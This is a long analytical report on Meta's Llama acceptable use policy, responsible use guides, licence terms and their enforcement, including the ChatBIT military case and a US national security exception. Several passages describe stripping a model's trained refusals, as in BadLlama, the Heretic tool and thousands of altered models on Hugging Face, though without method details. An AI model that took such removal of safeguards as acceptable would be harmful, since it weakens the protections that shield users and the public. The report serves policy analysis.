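Suppose a small American firm wants to build an English-language chatbot that explains common illnesses and medicines. It chooses Llama 4 Scout and follows Meta's advice step by step. The firm and its numbers are invented.

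The firm begins with a content policy. Meta suggests starting from the MLCommons hazards, and the guides recommend interviewing likely users to find out what could go wrong. The firm decides that the chatbot may explain what a drug does and list its side effects, but may not diagnose anyone or suggest a dose. The chatbot must direct anyone who describes an emergency to the emergency services. The hard cases fall in between, such as when a user asks whether two medicines are safe together.

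Next, the firm fine-tunes the model on sample questions and answers. Meta advises using examples that represent real users and having two or three people review each one. For this product, some of the reviewers should be clinicians, which will be expensive for a small firm. Meta also warns against deleting all disturbing material, because a model trained without any messages about overdoses may fail to recognise one.

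The firm also has to write a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Meta offers a template in the Llama 4 card and expects developers to adapt it. The template bans phrases such as "it's important to" and "Remember" to avoid a preachy tone. A health chatbot may need those words to tell someone to see a doctor, so the firm should rewrite that part.

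Filtering is harder. A list of banned words is easy to set up, but the guides note that sexual terms also have medical uses. Llama Guard classifies text by its meaning, but its category for specialised advice covers any answer that contains specialised medical advice. Turning that category on may block many of the answers the firm wants to give, while turning it off leaves no check for the product's most likely kind of harm. The best solution is probably to retrain Llama Guard on answers that clinicians have labelled, and Meta supplies example code for this.

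If the chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day and 100 are unsafe, then at Meta's error rates for English the filter would catch 69 of those and miss 31. It would also flag about 1,090 of the 9,900 safe answers, so only about one flagged answer in 17 would be unsafe. These rates are averages over 13 hazards, and Meta has not disclosed the make-up of its test set, so the firm's results could be much better or worse. The firm has to measure them on its own conversations.

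Meta recommends testing with a mix of automatic benchmarks, human reviewers and red-teaming by people from varied backgrounds, and repeating the tests after each change. The 2023 and 2024 guides set no pass mark, so developers must decide how many dangerous answers are too many. Developers also can't rely on Meta's results if they run Scout on a single H100 processor to save money, because the model fits on one only in compressed form and Meta ran all its reported tests on the uncompressed model.

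After launch, the firm adds thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and a comment box. Meta advises tracking how often users report answers and reading a sample of the rest. The sample is especially important here because a patient who gets a plausible but wrong answer about a drug has no reason to report it.

Most of this work is optional:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Write a content policy | Advice |
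| Fine-tune the model and test it | Advice |
| Install Llama Guard or another filter | Advice |
| Collect and review user reports | Advice |
| Avoid the unlicensed practice of medicine | Required by the use policy |
| Tell users about known dangers of the system | Required by the use policy |
| Avoid passing off the chatbot's output as a person's | Required by the use policy |
| Display "Built with Llama" | Required by the licence |

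Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* states that a firm accepts the policy by using the model. Health and consumer law might require more of it.

### Who carries the responsibility

Critics object that the guides shift responsibility to developers without binding anyone. New America's commentary is the fullest statement of the complaint about shifting responsibility, though it is more sympathetic than its best-known line about trust suggests. New America accepts that expecting developers to foresee abuse and test for it is "a lot to ask, but it is not too much". It asked Meta to make the advice more specific by working through hypothetical products and saying more about choosing a use, since a chatbot that answers questions on only one subject is easier to protect.

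Meta addressed little of this in the 2024 editions. It added sample questions, such as one about how a Ponzi scheme works, and more detail on tools and code. But it did not work through a complete product, and the paragraph on choosing a use is the same in September 2024 as in July 2023.

In its defence, Meta argues that the right protections depend on the product, and that its approach gives developers "more power to customize their products so they're safer". This is a good argument, though a limited one. New America itself points out that a chatbot for a personnel department should probably exclude descriptions of the body that a medical chatbot needs. Meta could not write one content policy for both, and it does not know which product a developer has in mind.

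But the argument only applies to decisions that depend on the use. How often Llama 4 breaks Meta's rules without a filter is a fact about the model, and Meta was in the best position to measure and publish it. The health firm would need that figure to decide how much filtering to pay for. The argument also doesn't apply to people who deploy Llama to do harm, since they know how they will use it and will not follow the guide.

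The second half of the objection is correct. The guides bind nobody, because the licence incorporates the use policy but not the guides. The *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* also excludes Meta's liability for indirect and consequential damages, even if someone had warned Meta that they were possible.

Meta could have made some of the advice binding. It already requires developers to display "Built with Llama", which anyone can check by looking at the product. A button for reporting harmful answers would be just as easy to check, yet Meta only recommends one. Requiring developers to red-team their products would be harder to enforce, because Meta would need to see their records.

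There is little evidence of how many developers follow the guides. The 2023 and 2024 editions contain no figures on this, and Meta cannot see what people do with downloaded models. The clearest example Meta gives of a developer following the guides is itself. In *Building Generative AI Features Responsibly* (2023), it said it was developing its new AI features in line with the Llama 2 guide, and it later said it had followed the guide's main steps for its Meta AI assistant. But Meta has far more money and safety staff than the health firm, so its experience is weak evidence of how smaller developers behave.

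In its response to the UK government before the 2023 AI Safety Summit, Meta (2023) nonetheless cited the guide and the Llama 2 paper as signs of a "thoughtful and careful approach". Publishing advice is useful, but it doesn't show that anyone followed it. Researchers could partly check this by sampling products that display "Built with Llama" and counting how many warn users about errors, let users report them, and block simple hostile prompts.

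## The acceptable use policy, clause by clause

The acceptable use policy is less than a thousand words long. Every user promises Meta to follow it, whereas the responsible use guides give advice. The first version, for Llama 2, lists four groups of forbidden uses. Meta has made substantial additions only once, with Llama 3.2 in September 2024.

### How the policy becomes part of the contract

The licence makes the policy binding. The Llama 3.2 version requires users to obey applicable laws and adhere to the policy, "which is hereby incorporated by reference into this Agreement". Meta's *LLAMA 2 Community License* (2023) already required users to follow the policy.

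A user accepts the licence by clicking "I Accept", or just by using or distributing any part of the model. The second route matters because many people get copies from someone else and never see Meta's button, but it is legally weaker. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, write that American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website only links to, unless the user had notice of them. Meta reduces the problem on Hugging Face by showing visitors the full licence and policy before they can download the model. Anyone who redistributes Llama must include a copy of the licence, which links to the policy but does not contain its text.

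Few developers of open-weight models make a use policy part of the licence, as Meta does. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found a use policy for only 106. About three in five had a permissive open-source licence, such as Apache 2.0, that grants broad rights without limiting use. Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, has published a usage policy, but neither its licences nor its model cards mention it. A Qwen user could reasonably argue that the licence already permits whatever the policy forbids, an argument unavailable to a Llama user because Llama's licence and policy are one agreement.

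In every version of the policy, users agree that they "will not use, or allow others to use" Llama for the forbidden purposes. A company that runs a Llama chatbot would clearly break this promise if it knowingly let customers write scam emails. It is less clear whether the company would also break it by failing to notice such emails, because Meta does not say how hard companies must look for misuse.

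### The four original groups

The first group of prohibited uses covers breaking the law or violating other people's rights. Meta's examples include terrorism, child exploitation, human trafficking and any other crime, as well as harassment and malware. A user can also break the policy by failing to report child sexual abuse material. Other examples are closer to ordinary business, such as discrimination in jobs, credit or housing, practising medicine or law without a licence, mishandling sensitive personal information, and infringing rights such as copyright.

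The second group covers activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm. It includes illegal weapons, drugs, and content that promotes violence, suicide or eating disorders. It also includes fields in which many people work lawfully: the military, warfare, espionage, the nuclear industry, and the operation of critical infrastructure, transport technology or heavy machinery.

Meta also forbids use for anything subject to ITAR, the US State Department's rules on exporting military equipment and the technical information that goes with it. A manufacturer with a valid export licence for a missile part would have the government's permission and still be in breach of Llama's terms. (Meta has since made an exception for some US defence users.)

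The third group is deception, and its heading limits it to people who "intentionally deceive or mislead others". Meta lists fraud, disinformation, defamation, spam, impersonation and fake reviews, as well as presenting Llama's output as the work of a person. Without the heading's limit, a manager who signs an email that Llama drafted would come close to breaking that last rule.

The fourth group has one item, which requires developers to "appropriately disclose to end users any known dangers" of their system. This is the closest the policy comes to a general safety duty for product developers. The word "known" weakens it, since a developer who tests carefully will have more to disclose than one who never tests. Still, no developer can claim complete ignorance, because Meta warns in the model cards that no one can predict everything a model will say.

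### What Meta changed in Llama 3.2

Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* and *Llama 3.1 Acceptable Use Policy* are almost identical except for the model's name. Meta therefore set nearly the same limits for a 7-billion-parameter chatbot in 2023 as for a 405-billion-parameter model that could search the web and run code. Two months after releasing Llama 3.1, Meta reworded one clause of the policy, extended another and added three.

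| Subject | Llama 2, 3 and 3.1 | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | Users need the "rights and consents required by applicable laws" to handle sensitive information | Adds information about identity; forbids use "unless you have obtained the right" | Very likely as 3.2 | As 3.2 |
| Safety measures | No clause | Users may not "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures" | Very likely as 3.2 | As 3.2 |
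| Military and weapons laws | Military, warfare, nuclear industries, espionage, ITAR | Adds US biological and chemical weapons acts | Very likely as 3.2 | As 3.2 |
| Outside tools | No clause | No interacting with tools "designed to generate unlawful content" or to engage in "unlawful or harmful conduct" | Very likely as 3.2 | As 3.2 |
| EU licensees | No exclusion | No licence for multimodal models | As 3.2 | As 3.2 |

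Meta's Llama 4 policy repeats the 3.2 policy word for word apart from the name. The Llama 3.3 policy almost certainly has the same text, since the versions before and after it match, but the evidence is less direct. Meta's *LLAMA 3.3 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2024) incorporates a separate policy for that model, and Meta's FAQ confirms that this policy contains the EU exclusion. In *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, the Hugging Face user ptrdvn quoted the exclusion from "section 5", and the policies before Llama 3.2 had only four sections.

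The ban on removing safety measures is the most important addition. Before it, a person could download Llama 3.1, train away its refusals and share the result without breaking any specific clause of the policy. The ban is in tension with the rest of the licence, which gives users the right to modify the model. Meta also does not define "safety measure". If the term includes trained refusals, a company may break the ban by teaching Llama to answer medical questions it used to refuse.

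The clause has no exception for research either. *BadLlama* removed the refusals from a Llama 2 model to show how little protection they gave. A team that did the same to Llama 3.2 would apparently need Meta's permission first. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024), which compares 30 developers' policies, warns that strict enforcement of such rules can limit researchers' access to models.

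The references to weapons laws change less. Meta had run an uplift study on chemical and biological weapons for Llama 3.1. That model's policy did not name either, but its bans on crime and illegal weapons already covered them, and the new wording makes this explicit. The new wording may also be too broad, because the chemical weapons act regulates some industrial chemicals with peaceful uses. A factory that handles them lawfully is engaged in an activity "subject to" the act, and would have to argue that its use of Llama put nobody at risk.

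Meta probably added identity to the privacy clause with its new image models in mind, since it told developers in its September 2024 guide to restrict questions that would identify a person in a picture. The other change could make the clause stricter in places with no privacy law. The old wording required consent only where the law did, so someone in such a place needed none, but the new wording requires them to have "obtained the right", and it is unclear how they could do that without a law that grants it.

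The clause on outside tools is the vaguest of the additions. Security firms use hacking software to test clients' networks with permission. If such software counts as designed for "harmful conduct", a firm that connects Llama to it is in breach even when the test is lawful.

### Older models keep the older rules

In July and August 2026, the Llama 2 and Llama 3 policies on Meta's website still had none of the Llama 3.2 additions, which include the ban on removing safety measures. People who use the older weights have therefore never agreed to that ban. The general bans still apply to them, so they may not use an altered model to write malware, but the older policies don't list altering a model as a prohibited use.

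Meta built the Llama 3.2 vision models on the Llama 3.1 text models, yet deliberately removing the refusals breaks a specific rule for the vision models but not for the text models. Older terms also spread through modified copies. Klyman cites a count of more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face under the Llama 2 licence. Companies that offer several versions have to keep track of the differences. Databricks' *Applicable model developer licenses and terms* lists Llama 3.3 separately from Llama 3.2 and states that customers are responsible for compliance.

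Meta might try to add the 2024 clauses to its older policies by editing them. Each one gives a web address for its "most recent copy", which suggests that the text can change. A commenter on Slashdot's *Meta's License for Its Llama 3.1 AI Model* (2025) pointed to an article warning that Meta could rewrite the policy at any time and trap existing users. But Meta's *LLAMA 3.1 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2024) does not expressly give Meta that power, and a court might not let it impose new duties on people who accepted the old ones. Meta has not added the 2024 clauses to the older policies, which is some evidence that it does not intend to. Keeping the earlier terms is fair to businesses that built products under them, though it leaves a gap in the safety rules.

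### The exclusion of EU licensees

The last addition, which has little to do with safety, applies to Meta's multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. Under the Llama 3.2 policy, Meta grants no rights in these models to individuals who live in the European Union or companies with their principal place of business there.

Meta had announced the decision two months earlier. According to Axios' *Meta won't offer future multimodal AI models in EU* (2024), the company blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Its complaint was about the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, not the AI Act. Meta wanted to train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by European users, and in June it had received an order to pause. It still planned to release the models in the United Kingdom, which has a nearly identical law, saying regulators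 there were less unpredictable.

The exclusion does not apply to people in the EU who use a finished product that contains the models. Meta adds in its FAQ that a company based outside the EU may sell such a product there and have staff in an EU office work on it. Those employees may not use the models for their own projects at home. An EU company may not take part in development or distribution, even if it belongs to the same group as a company that may.

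For Llama 3.2, the clause covers the two larger models but not the two small text models. It has no effect on Llama 3.3, which is text-only, as a member of Meta's team confirmed in reply to ptrdvn. But both Llama 4 models accept images, so a company based in Paris or Berlin has no licence for either.

Meta also backed this clause with a technical barrier. Durner reported in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* that the Hugging Face pages for the Llama 3.2 multimodal models blocked access from the EU. This can stop people in the EU from downloading the models directly, but not from getting a copy from someone outside the EU.

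### Licence terms aimed at competitors

Two other restrictions are in the licence, not the use policy. One is the 700-million-user limit. A company above the limit needs Meta's permission, which Meta may refuse at its "sole discretion". The limit counts the users of the company and its affiliates in the calendar month before a version's release, so a firm that passes it a year later keeps its rights to that version but would need permission for the next one. The limit applies however the company plans to use the model, so it protects Meta's business more than the public.

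Llama's license also used to ban training other models with its output. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, a lawyer's marked-up comparison, shows that Meta deleted the ban in July 2024. Developers may now, for example, train their own models on practice questions and answers written by the 405-billion-parameter model.

This change may have loosened the safety rules too. Meta explains in its FAQ that a model trained on Llama's answers might not contain any part of Llama, so the developer doesn't have to display "Built with Llama". The FAQ doesn't mention any duty to pass on the use policy. A developer could apparently train a capable model this way and release it with no limits on use, though a court might still treat the new model as a derivative of Llama.

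### Unclear terms

Meta's FAQ describes critical infrastructure as whatever governments consider essential to society and the economy, including bridges, tunnels and utilities. In its example, an electric company may not use Llama to help manage the city of Burlington's grid. But a company registered in Germany as an operator of critical infrastructure may use Llama for work unrelated to operating it. Such a company could therefore use Llama to write job advertisements. Forecasting demand and scheduling repair crews are less clear, and Meta gives no test for such cases.

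The policy does not define "military". The heading of the second group refers to activities that present a risk of death or injury, and the list below it includes uses "related to" the military. On a narrow reading, Meta forbids only the military uses that could hurt someone. On a broad reading, it treats every military use as dangerous, including an army hospital's appointment letters or a defence contractor's payroll. The heading supports the narrow reading, but the words "related to" support the broad one, which a cautious lawyer would advise a client to assume.

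Meta defines disinformation as false or misleading information that "is intended to (or does) mislead or deceive". The words in brackets would cover honest mistakes, which are common in language model output. But the heading refers to intentional deception, so an honest mistake probably doesn't violate the policy.

The ban on illegal activity depends on whose law applies. California law governs the licence, but the policy does not specify which country's law determines whether a use is illegal. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, asks in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* what happens if laws conflict or are unjust. On a literal reading, a journalist who uses Llama to draft an article that her government has banned would breach the policy.

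In its FAQ, Meta invites researchers, government agencies and others whose planned uses are or may be prohibited to write to it, and says it considers requests case by case. This is useful for people who can wait, but Meta does not explain what standard it applies. The FAQ shows how Meta interprets its own rules, but the licence does not incorporate it, and Meta can change its interpretation.

### What the policy leaves out

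Klyman counted 127 different restrictions across the 30 policies. Anthropic's was the most detailed, with 69, followed by OpenAI's and Cohere's with 46 each. Nine developers restricted political content and seven restricted surveillance, but Meta mentions neither by name. Its bans on disinformation, espionage and misuse of personal information cover some of the same uses. They would not obviously prohibit a campaign from using Llama to write thousands of truthful, personally targeted political messages.

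A low count doesn't prove that a policy is weak, because Klyman counted distinct phrases. A developer whose entire policy was "do nothing illegal" would score one point for a very broad ban. Meta's broad ban on crime likewise covers many uses it does not list.

The more serious omissions are duties to test, filter and provide user reporting, which Meta left to the guides. In the policy, Meta asks people to report violations but doesn't require it. Meta also set no rule on how much supervision an AI agent needs, although Llama 4's developer guide covers agents. The policy is a list of forbidden purposes, so it suits deliberate misuse better than carelessness. A developer who means well but carelessly builds a health chatbot that gives wrong doses has broken little in the policy, except perhaps the duty to disclose known dangers.

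### Whether Llama is open source

Meta promoted Llama as open source for years, and the use policy is one of the main reasons critics objected. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, an open source licence may not discriminate against people, groups or fields of work. In its response to Llama 2, the organisation argued that the 700-million-user limit breaks the rule on people and groups, and that the use policy breaks the rule on fields of work. It reasoned that nobody can know in advance which uses will prove valuable. The Linux kernel ended up in medical devices, airplanes and rockets because its licence did not rule them out. Meta's bans on uses involving critical infrastructure and controlled substances could block beneficial work, since many controlled substances are also medicines.

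The Free Software Foundation reached a similar verdict on Llama 3.1 in January 2025. Slashdot quotes it as concluding that "this is not a free software license and you should not use it". The foundation also objected that the licence gives Meta powers that belong to elected lawmakers.

In a later post, *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative also objected to the EU exclusion, saying that Meta had shut out Europeans "without explanation". This is overstated, because the exclusion applies only to multimodal models and Meta had given its reasons to the press, though not in the policy.

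Meta replied in October 2024, after the Open Source Initiative published a separate definition for AI that requires developers to give details of their training data. "There is no single open source AI definition," a spokesperson said, according to Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024), adding that older definitions do not capture the complexity of today's models. This is a reasonable answer on training data, which ordinary software doesn't have, but it doesn't address the complaint about use limits, which rests on the older definition and would apply equally to any software with such limits.

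Meta has a better argument in its FAQ, which is that the licence balances open access with protections against misuse. Chae and colleagues support this, arguing that standard open-source licences suit open-weight models poorly because they leave no room for bans on dangerous uses. If they are right, a developer has to choose between the open-source label and an enforceable ban on, say, helping with weapons. Meta's critics would reply that weapons are already illegal, and that the clauses that add most to existing law restrict lawful work, such as running a power grid.

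Meta eventually gave way on the "open source" label. An April 2025 Euronews article, excerpted on the Open Source Initiative's *Euro News* page, reported that the company was calling Llama 4 "open weight" instead.

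## How the acceptable use policy is enforced

Meta can try to enforce the use policy in four steps: it gets users to accept the terms, takes reports of violations, ends the licence, and goes to court. When Llama runs on someone else's computer, each step after the first depends on Meta finding out what that person is doing. Meta has also offered the Llama API, which runs the model on Meta's own machines and gives the company much more information and control.

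| Step | Downloaded copy | Meta's hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Meta can record who asks it for the model, but not who gets a copy elsewhere | Developers need an access key from Meta |
| Detection | Meta relies on reports, news stories and published work | Meta can check prompts and answers |
| Termination | The user must delete the model, but Meta cannot verify this | Meta can cut off access |
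| Lawsuit | Meta must identify the user and find evidence elsewhere | Meta has account data and may have kept the evidence |

### Acceptance and reports

Meta learns little when someone clicks "I Accept", because a person who plans to break the policy can click it too. The company screened applicants only for the first LLaMA.

Meta provides a dedicated email address for reporting violations of the policy and unlicensed uses. It has separate channels for reporting faults in the model, risky output and security bugs. It does not explain how it investigates a report or what action may follow.

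A useful report has to come from someone who knows about the misuse and that Llama was involved. The victim of a scam email can rarely tell which model wrote it. An employee of the offending company might know, or a researcher who reads about a forbidden use in a published paper.

In the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Stanford CRFM gave Meta zero on both indicators about enforcement because Meta disclosed nothing on either. One covers how a developer enforces its use policy, and the other covers enforcement statistics, such as the number of violations found. A developer can earn the first point by describing how it detects, reviews and responds to violations, but a line reserving the right to close accounts is not enough. It can also earn both points by stating that it does not enforce its policy. Nobody outside Meta can tell what it does with reports of violations, including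 whether it ignores them.

Meta also got no credit for explaining how it handles reports of real-world misuse. But it did get points for its bug bounty, which pays people who find security flaws, and for its rules on disclosing those flaws.

On its hosted service, Meta can look for violations without waiting for a report. Meta states in its *Llama API Data Commitments* that it uses prompts and answers for four purposes, including ensuring "adherence to the Acceptable Use Policy". ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded in May 2026 that Meta had given itself the right to keep, potentially indefinitely, content its systems flag as a possible violation.

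### Ending the licence

The first LLaMA licence, Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement*, ended automatically if a user broke any of its terms. Under the later community licences, Meta "may terminate" the agreement after a breach, so a user keeps the licence unless Meta learns of the breach and decides to act.

Termination can still hurt a company that has built products on Llama, because it would have to stop using the model and delete it. ConductAtlas notes that the Llama 3 licence does not specify a period for correcting the problem first. Someone running a private copy at home, however, could ignore a termination notice with little risk of discovery.

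Meta's terms for the hosted service, which it renamed the Meta Model API Terms of Service in July 2026, give it a faster remedy. Meta can itself suspend or end a developer's access if it "reasonably believes" that the developer has broken the rules. ConductAtlas found no defined notice period in the terms.

### Legal action

To win a lawsuit over a downloaded copy, Meta would have to identify the user, show that the user had accepted the licence, and prove the forbidden use. Under the Llama 3.1 licence, all disputes go to the California courts. Damages could be hard to establish, since Meta gives the model away and may lose no money when someone misuses it. A court order to stop the misuse would be more useful, if the defendant obeyed it.

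Meta could also claim copyright infringement, even against people who never accepted the contract. But copyright may not protect model weights, because a computer calculates them during training and no person writes them.

Meta is not known to have ended a Llama licence or sued anyone over a forbidden use. It has sent legal notices, which are cheaper than lawsuits and can work without a court. Less than a month after the first LLaMA came out, a company acting for Meta sent the code-hosting site GitHub a *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), asking it to remove a project called llama-dl. The company alleged that the project hosted the model or helped people download it without permission, but did not accuse anyone of putting the model to a forbidden use. GitHub applied the request to 403 repositories, most of them copies of the original.

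A closer case in 2026 involved Heretic, a free program that removes a model's refusals by altering its weights. According to AI-RADAR's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*, the project received a legal notice from Meta by email and took down its altered Llama models from every repository it controlled. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* adds that the notice came from a services provider representing Meta.

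The evidence does not establish that Meta's legal notice to Heretic was the first enforcement of the ban on removing safety measures. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* reports that the full legal claims are not public. Meta might have relied on that ban, which applies only from Llama 3.2 onward, or on another term, such as the rules on naming modified models.

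Heretic's developers complied with the notice, though they openly mocked Meta's demand. They also set up a copy of the project on a German hosting site and began working on ways to keep its models available without relying on any one provider. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that Hugging Face lists more than 6,000 models altered by the same general method, from various developers, up from about 600 in 2024.

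### The ChatBIT case

The best-known violation of Llama's terms came to light through an academic paper. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) described ChatBIT, a chatbot the researchers had built on a Llama model to answer military questions. The six researchers came from the Beijing Institute of Technology, Minzu University and two institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). They wanted a tool for open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information, and fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 dialogue records collected online.

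Reuters first reported the story on 1 November 2024 in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). According to the article, the researchers also hoped to explore using ChatBIT for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. The researchers did not say whether anyone had put it into service.

Accounts differ on which Llama they used. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 13B and date its release to February 2023, but Llama 2 came out that July. OODA Loop's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* carries a version of the Reuters report that uses the name "Llama 13B". A commentary from RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, refers to Llama 2. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, also refers to Llama 2, but cites Meta's paper on the first LLaMA and describes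 a model trained on one trillion tokens, whereas Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion.

The Chinese paper's abstract gives the base model as LLaMA-13B, the name and spelling of the first version, so it is much more likely that the researchers used that version.

The difference matters because that model had no separate acceptable use policy. Its licence itself banned "military purposes". If the researchers used it, they broke that licence and automatically lost any rights they had under it. If they used Llama 2, they broke the use policy's ban on military use, and Meta would have had to terminate the licence.

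Zhang and colleagues tested ChatBIT against only one other model, Vicuna-13B, itself a fine-tuned LLaMA. ChatBIT scored between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on four measures of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference text. An answer can share many words with the reference and still get an important fact wrong, so this is weak evidence of military value. Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT had beaten models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. Cheung shows that the 90% figure was a claim about Vicuna and did not come from the military tests.

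Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use of Meta's models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". A Meta spokesperson argued that the role of a "single, and outdated, version" of an American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI, according to the Reuters report published in Pakistan Today. That argument may be right about the military balance, but it does not address whether Meta could enforce its terms.

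Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. Her comparison is misleading because the researchers were adapting a model that Meta had already trained. Vicuna's developers had used only about 70,000 conversations for the same kind of adaptation. Her doubts about what ChatBIT could do were more reasonable, because the tests measured so little.

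Meta is not known to have taken any enforcement action over ChatBIT. GZERO Media wrote that Meta had taken "unspecified action against the developers", but Pomfret and Pang of Reuters reported only that Meta said it took measures to prevent misuse. GZERO Media probably misread that general statement as a response to ChatBIT. Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US national security users, which Fortune (2024) contrasted with the licence's ban on military use.

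Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned defence company, also used Llama 2 to help plan the jamming of enemy radar in simulated air combat. Cheung reports that this improved the score for their jamming strategies by about 25% to 31%. Researchers at an institute under Norinco, an arms manufacturer under US sanctions, explored using Llama 2 to control simulated forces in military exercises. The acceptable use policy clearly applied to Llama 2. Like ChatBIT, these projects became known because the researchers published their work, and a military laboratory could hide its use of Llama by keeping its results secret.

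### The debate over enforceability

Cheung concludes that Llama's restrictions are "paper tigers" because they cannot hold a body like the PLA to account. RSIS similarly notes that people can modify a model for new purposes once its developer has released it. This is hard to dispute for foreign states, since a Chinese military institute has little reason to obey a California court and Meta has no practical way to inspect its computers. William Hannas of Georgetown University told Reuters that he saw no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar". He was also thinking of the extensive collaboration between Chinese and American scientists, which no change to Llama's licence would affect.

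The policy also does little to deter anonymous criminals. Someone willing to risk prison for fraud is unlikely to worry about losing the right to use a free model, and Meta would have to identify that person before it could revoke that right.

Companies with lawyers have more reason to comply because they have assets, a reputation and products that would stop working if they had to delete Llama. The required "Built with Llama" label also makes them easier to find, and a company that displays it could hardly claim that it had no notice of the terms. But these companies are often the least likely to do serious harm. The policy may fail to stop a scammer yet lead a cautious electricity company to give up a useful and safe application because its lawyers cannot tell whether the ban on operating critical infrastructure covers it.

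How much the policy deters companies is unknown. There are no published figures on projects that companies dropped or changed because of it, and Meta's silence about enforcement makes it harder for them to judge the risk of enforcement.

Even a policy that Meta seldom enforces can help to shift liability. Under the Llama 3.1 licence, users must cover Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of the model. If a patient sued Meta over bad advice from a company's health chatbot, Meta could point to the ban on unlicensed medical practice and ask the company to pay. But the licence would not by itself prevent the lawsuit, because the patient never signed it. Meta could also recover only what the company was able to pay, and it could recover nothing from an anonymous scammer.

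Meta's protection may also weaken after it ends a licence. In the first LLaMA licence, the duty to cover Meta's losses explicitly survived termination. The Llama 3.1 licence lists the sections that survive but omits the one containing this duty. A court might still apply the duty to harm done before the licence ended, but Meta's wording leaves this open to dispute.

Stricter enforcement would also have drawbacks. Klyman's warning about researchers applies to people who remove Llama's refusals to study its risks, because they tend to publish their names and methods and are much easier to pursue than criminals. Stanford CRFM found that Meta had not disclosed whether it would take legal action against outsiders who test its models in good faith. Meta could promise not to sue them and still act against companies that use Llama in forbidden ways. It could also publish how many reports it receives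 and how many licences it ends, since it can count both without knowing what people do with private copies.

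## The 2024 exception for US national security use

Meta has publicly exempted one group of users from its ban on military use. On 4 November 2024, Clegg announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Meta was making Llama available to US government agencies, "including those that are working on defense and national security applications", and to companies supporting their work. He named 14 such companies, including the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, the defence technology firms Anduril and Palantir, and cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

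Most of Clegg's examples sound like office work. Oracle was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster. Lockheed Martin was using it to write code and analyse data. The exception was Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and builds AI software for governments, which was fine-tuning Llama for missions such as "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". Clegg added that language models could help with logistics, cyber defence and tracking terrorist financing. He did not mention weapons or choosing targets.

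Clegg mentioned America's "closest allies" but did not grant them access. A Meta spokesperson told Bloomberg that similar agencies and contractors in the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would also get access (*Meta Opens Its AI Models To US Defence Agencies And Contractors*, Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, 2024). These are the other four members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance, and the spokesperson's list did not include Israel.

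### Permission outside the public terms

Bloomberg and The New York Times, in a report carried by Deccan Herald, describe the change as an exception to the acceptable use policy. Clegg did not mention the policy, and Meta did not rewrite it. Meta's Llama 3 policy still banned military use in August 2026. Its Llama 4 policy, issued five months after Clegg's post, also bans military use, with no exception for any government. Someone who read only the licence and the policy would conclude that the US Army may not use Llama for military work.

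Meta can make an exception without editing the public text, either by signing a separate licence with an agency or contractor or by promising not to enforce the ban against them. A signed licence can define the permitted work and set out what happens if Meta changes its mind. Clegg's blog post gives a weapons company's lawyers much less to rely on, because it does not define a national security application or explain whether a subcontractor qualifies.

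Meta is not known to have published any separate terms. The closest thing is an FAQ paragraph in which Meta invites government agencies and their partners to write in about prohibited uses. The 14 companies may have got permission this way, but Meta has not confirmed it and does not list the requests it grants.

Lifting the military ban alone might not be enough. The same clause forbids work subject to ITAR, the US rules on military exports, which cover much of what a defence contractor does. The Llama 4 policy also forbids removing safety measures or enabling "functionality disabled by Meta". A contractor that retrained Llama 4 to answer questions about warfare would seem to need an exemption from that rule too. Meta presumably meant to allow such work but has not done so in any public document.

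| Subject | What Meta disclosed | What Meta did not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | US agencies and their private partners may use Llama | The licence, waiver or other document that gives permission |
| Uses | Examples such as aircraft maintenance and planning operations | Which military uses it allows and which it still forbids |
| Oversight | Countries are responsible for lawful and ethical use | Whether Meta reviews any use or can withdraw permission |
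| Contractors | The names of the main partners | Their duties on testing, security and reporting failures |
| Safety testing | Nothing specific to military use | Whether Meta tested Llama for these uses, and the results |

Bloomberg reported that Meta would have no say in how the agencies or their partners use Llama, which would give it less formal control over them than over ordinary commercial users. For oversight, Clegg pointed instead to the commitments that the US and many allies made in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is not legally binding.

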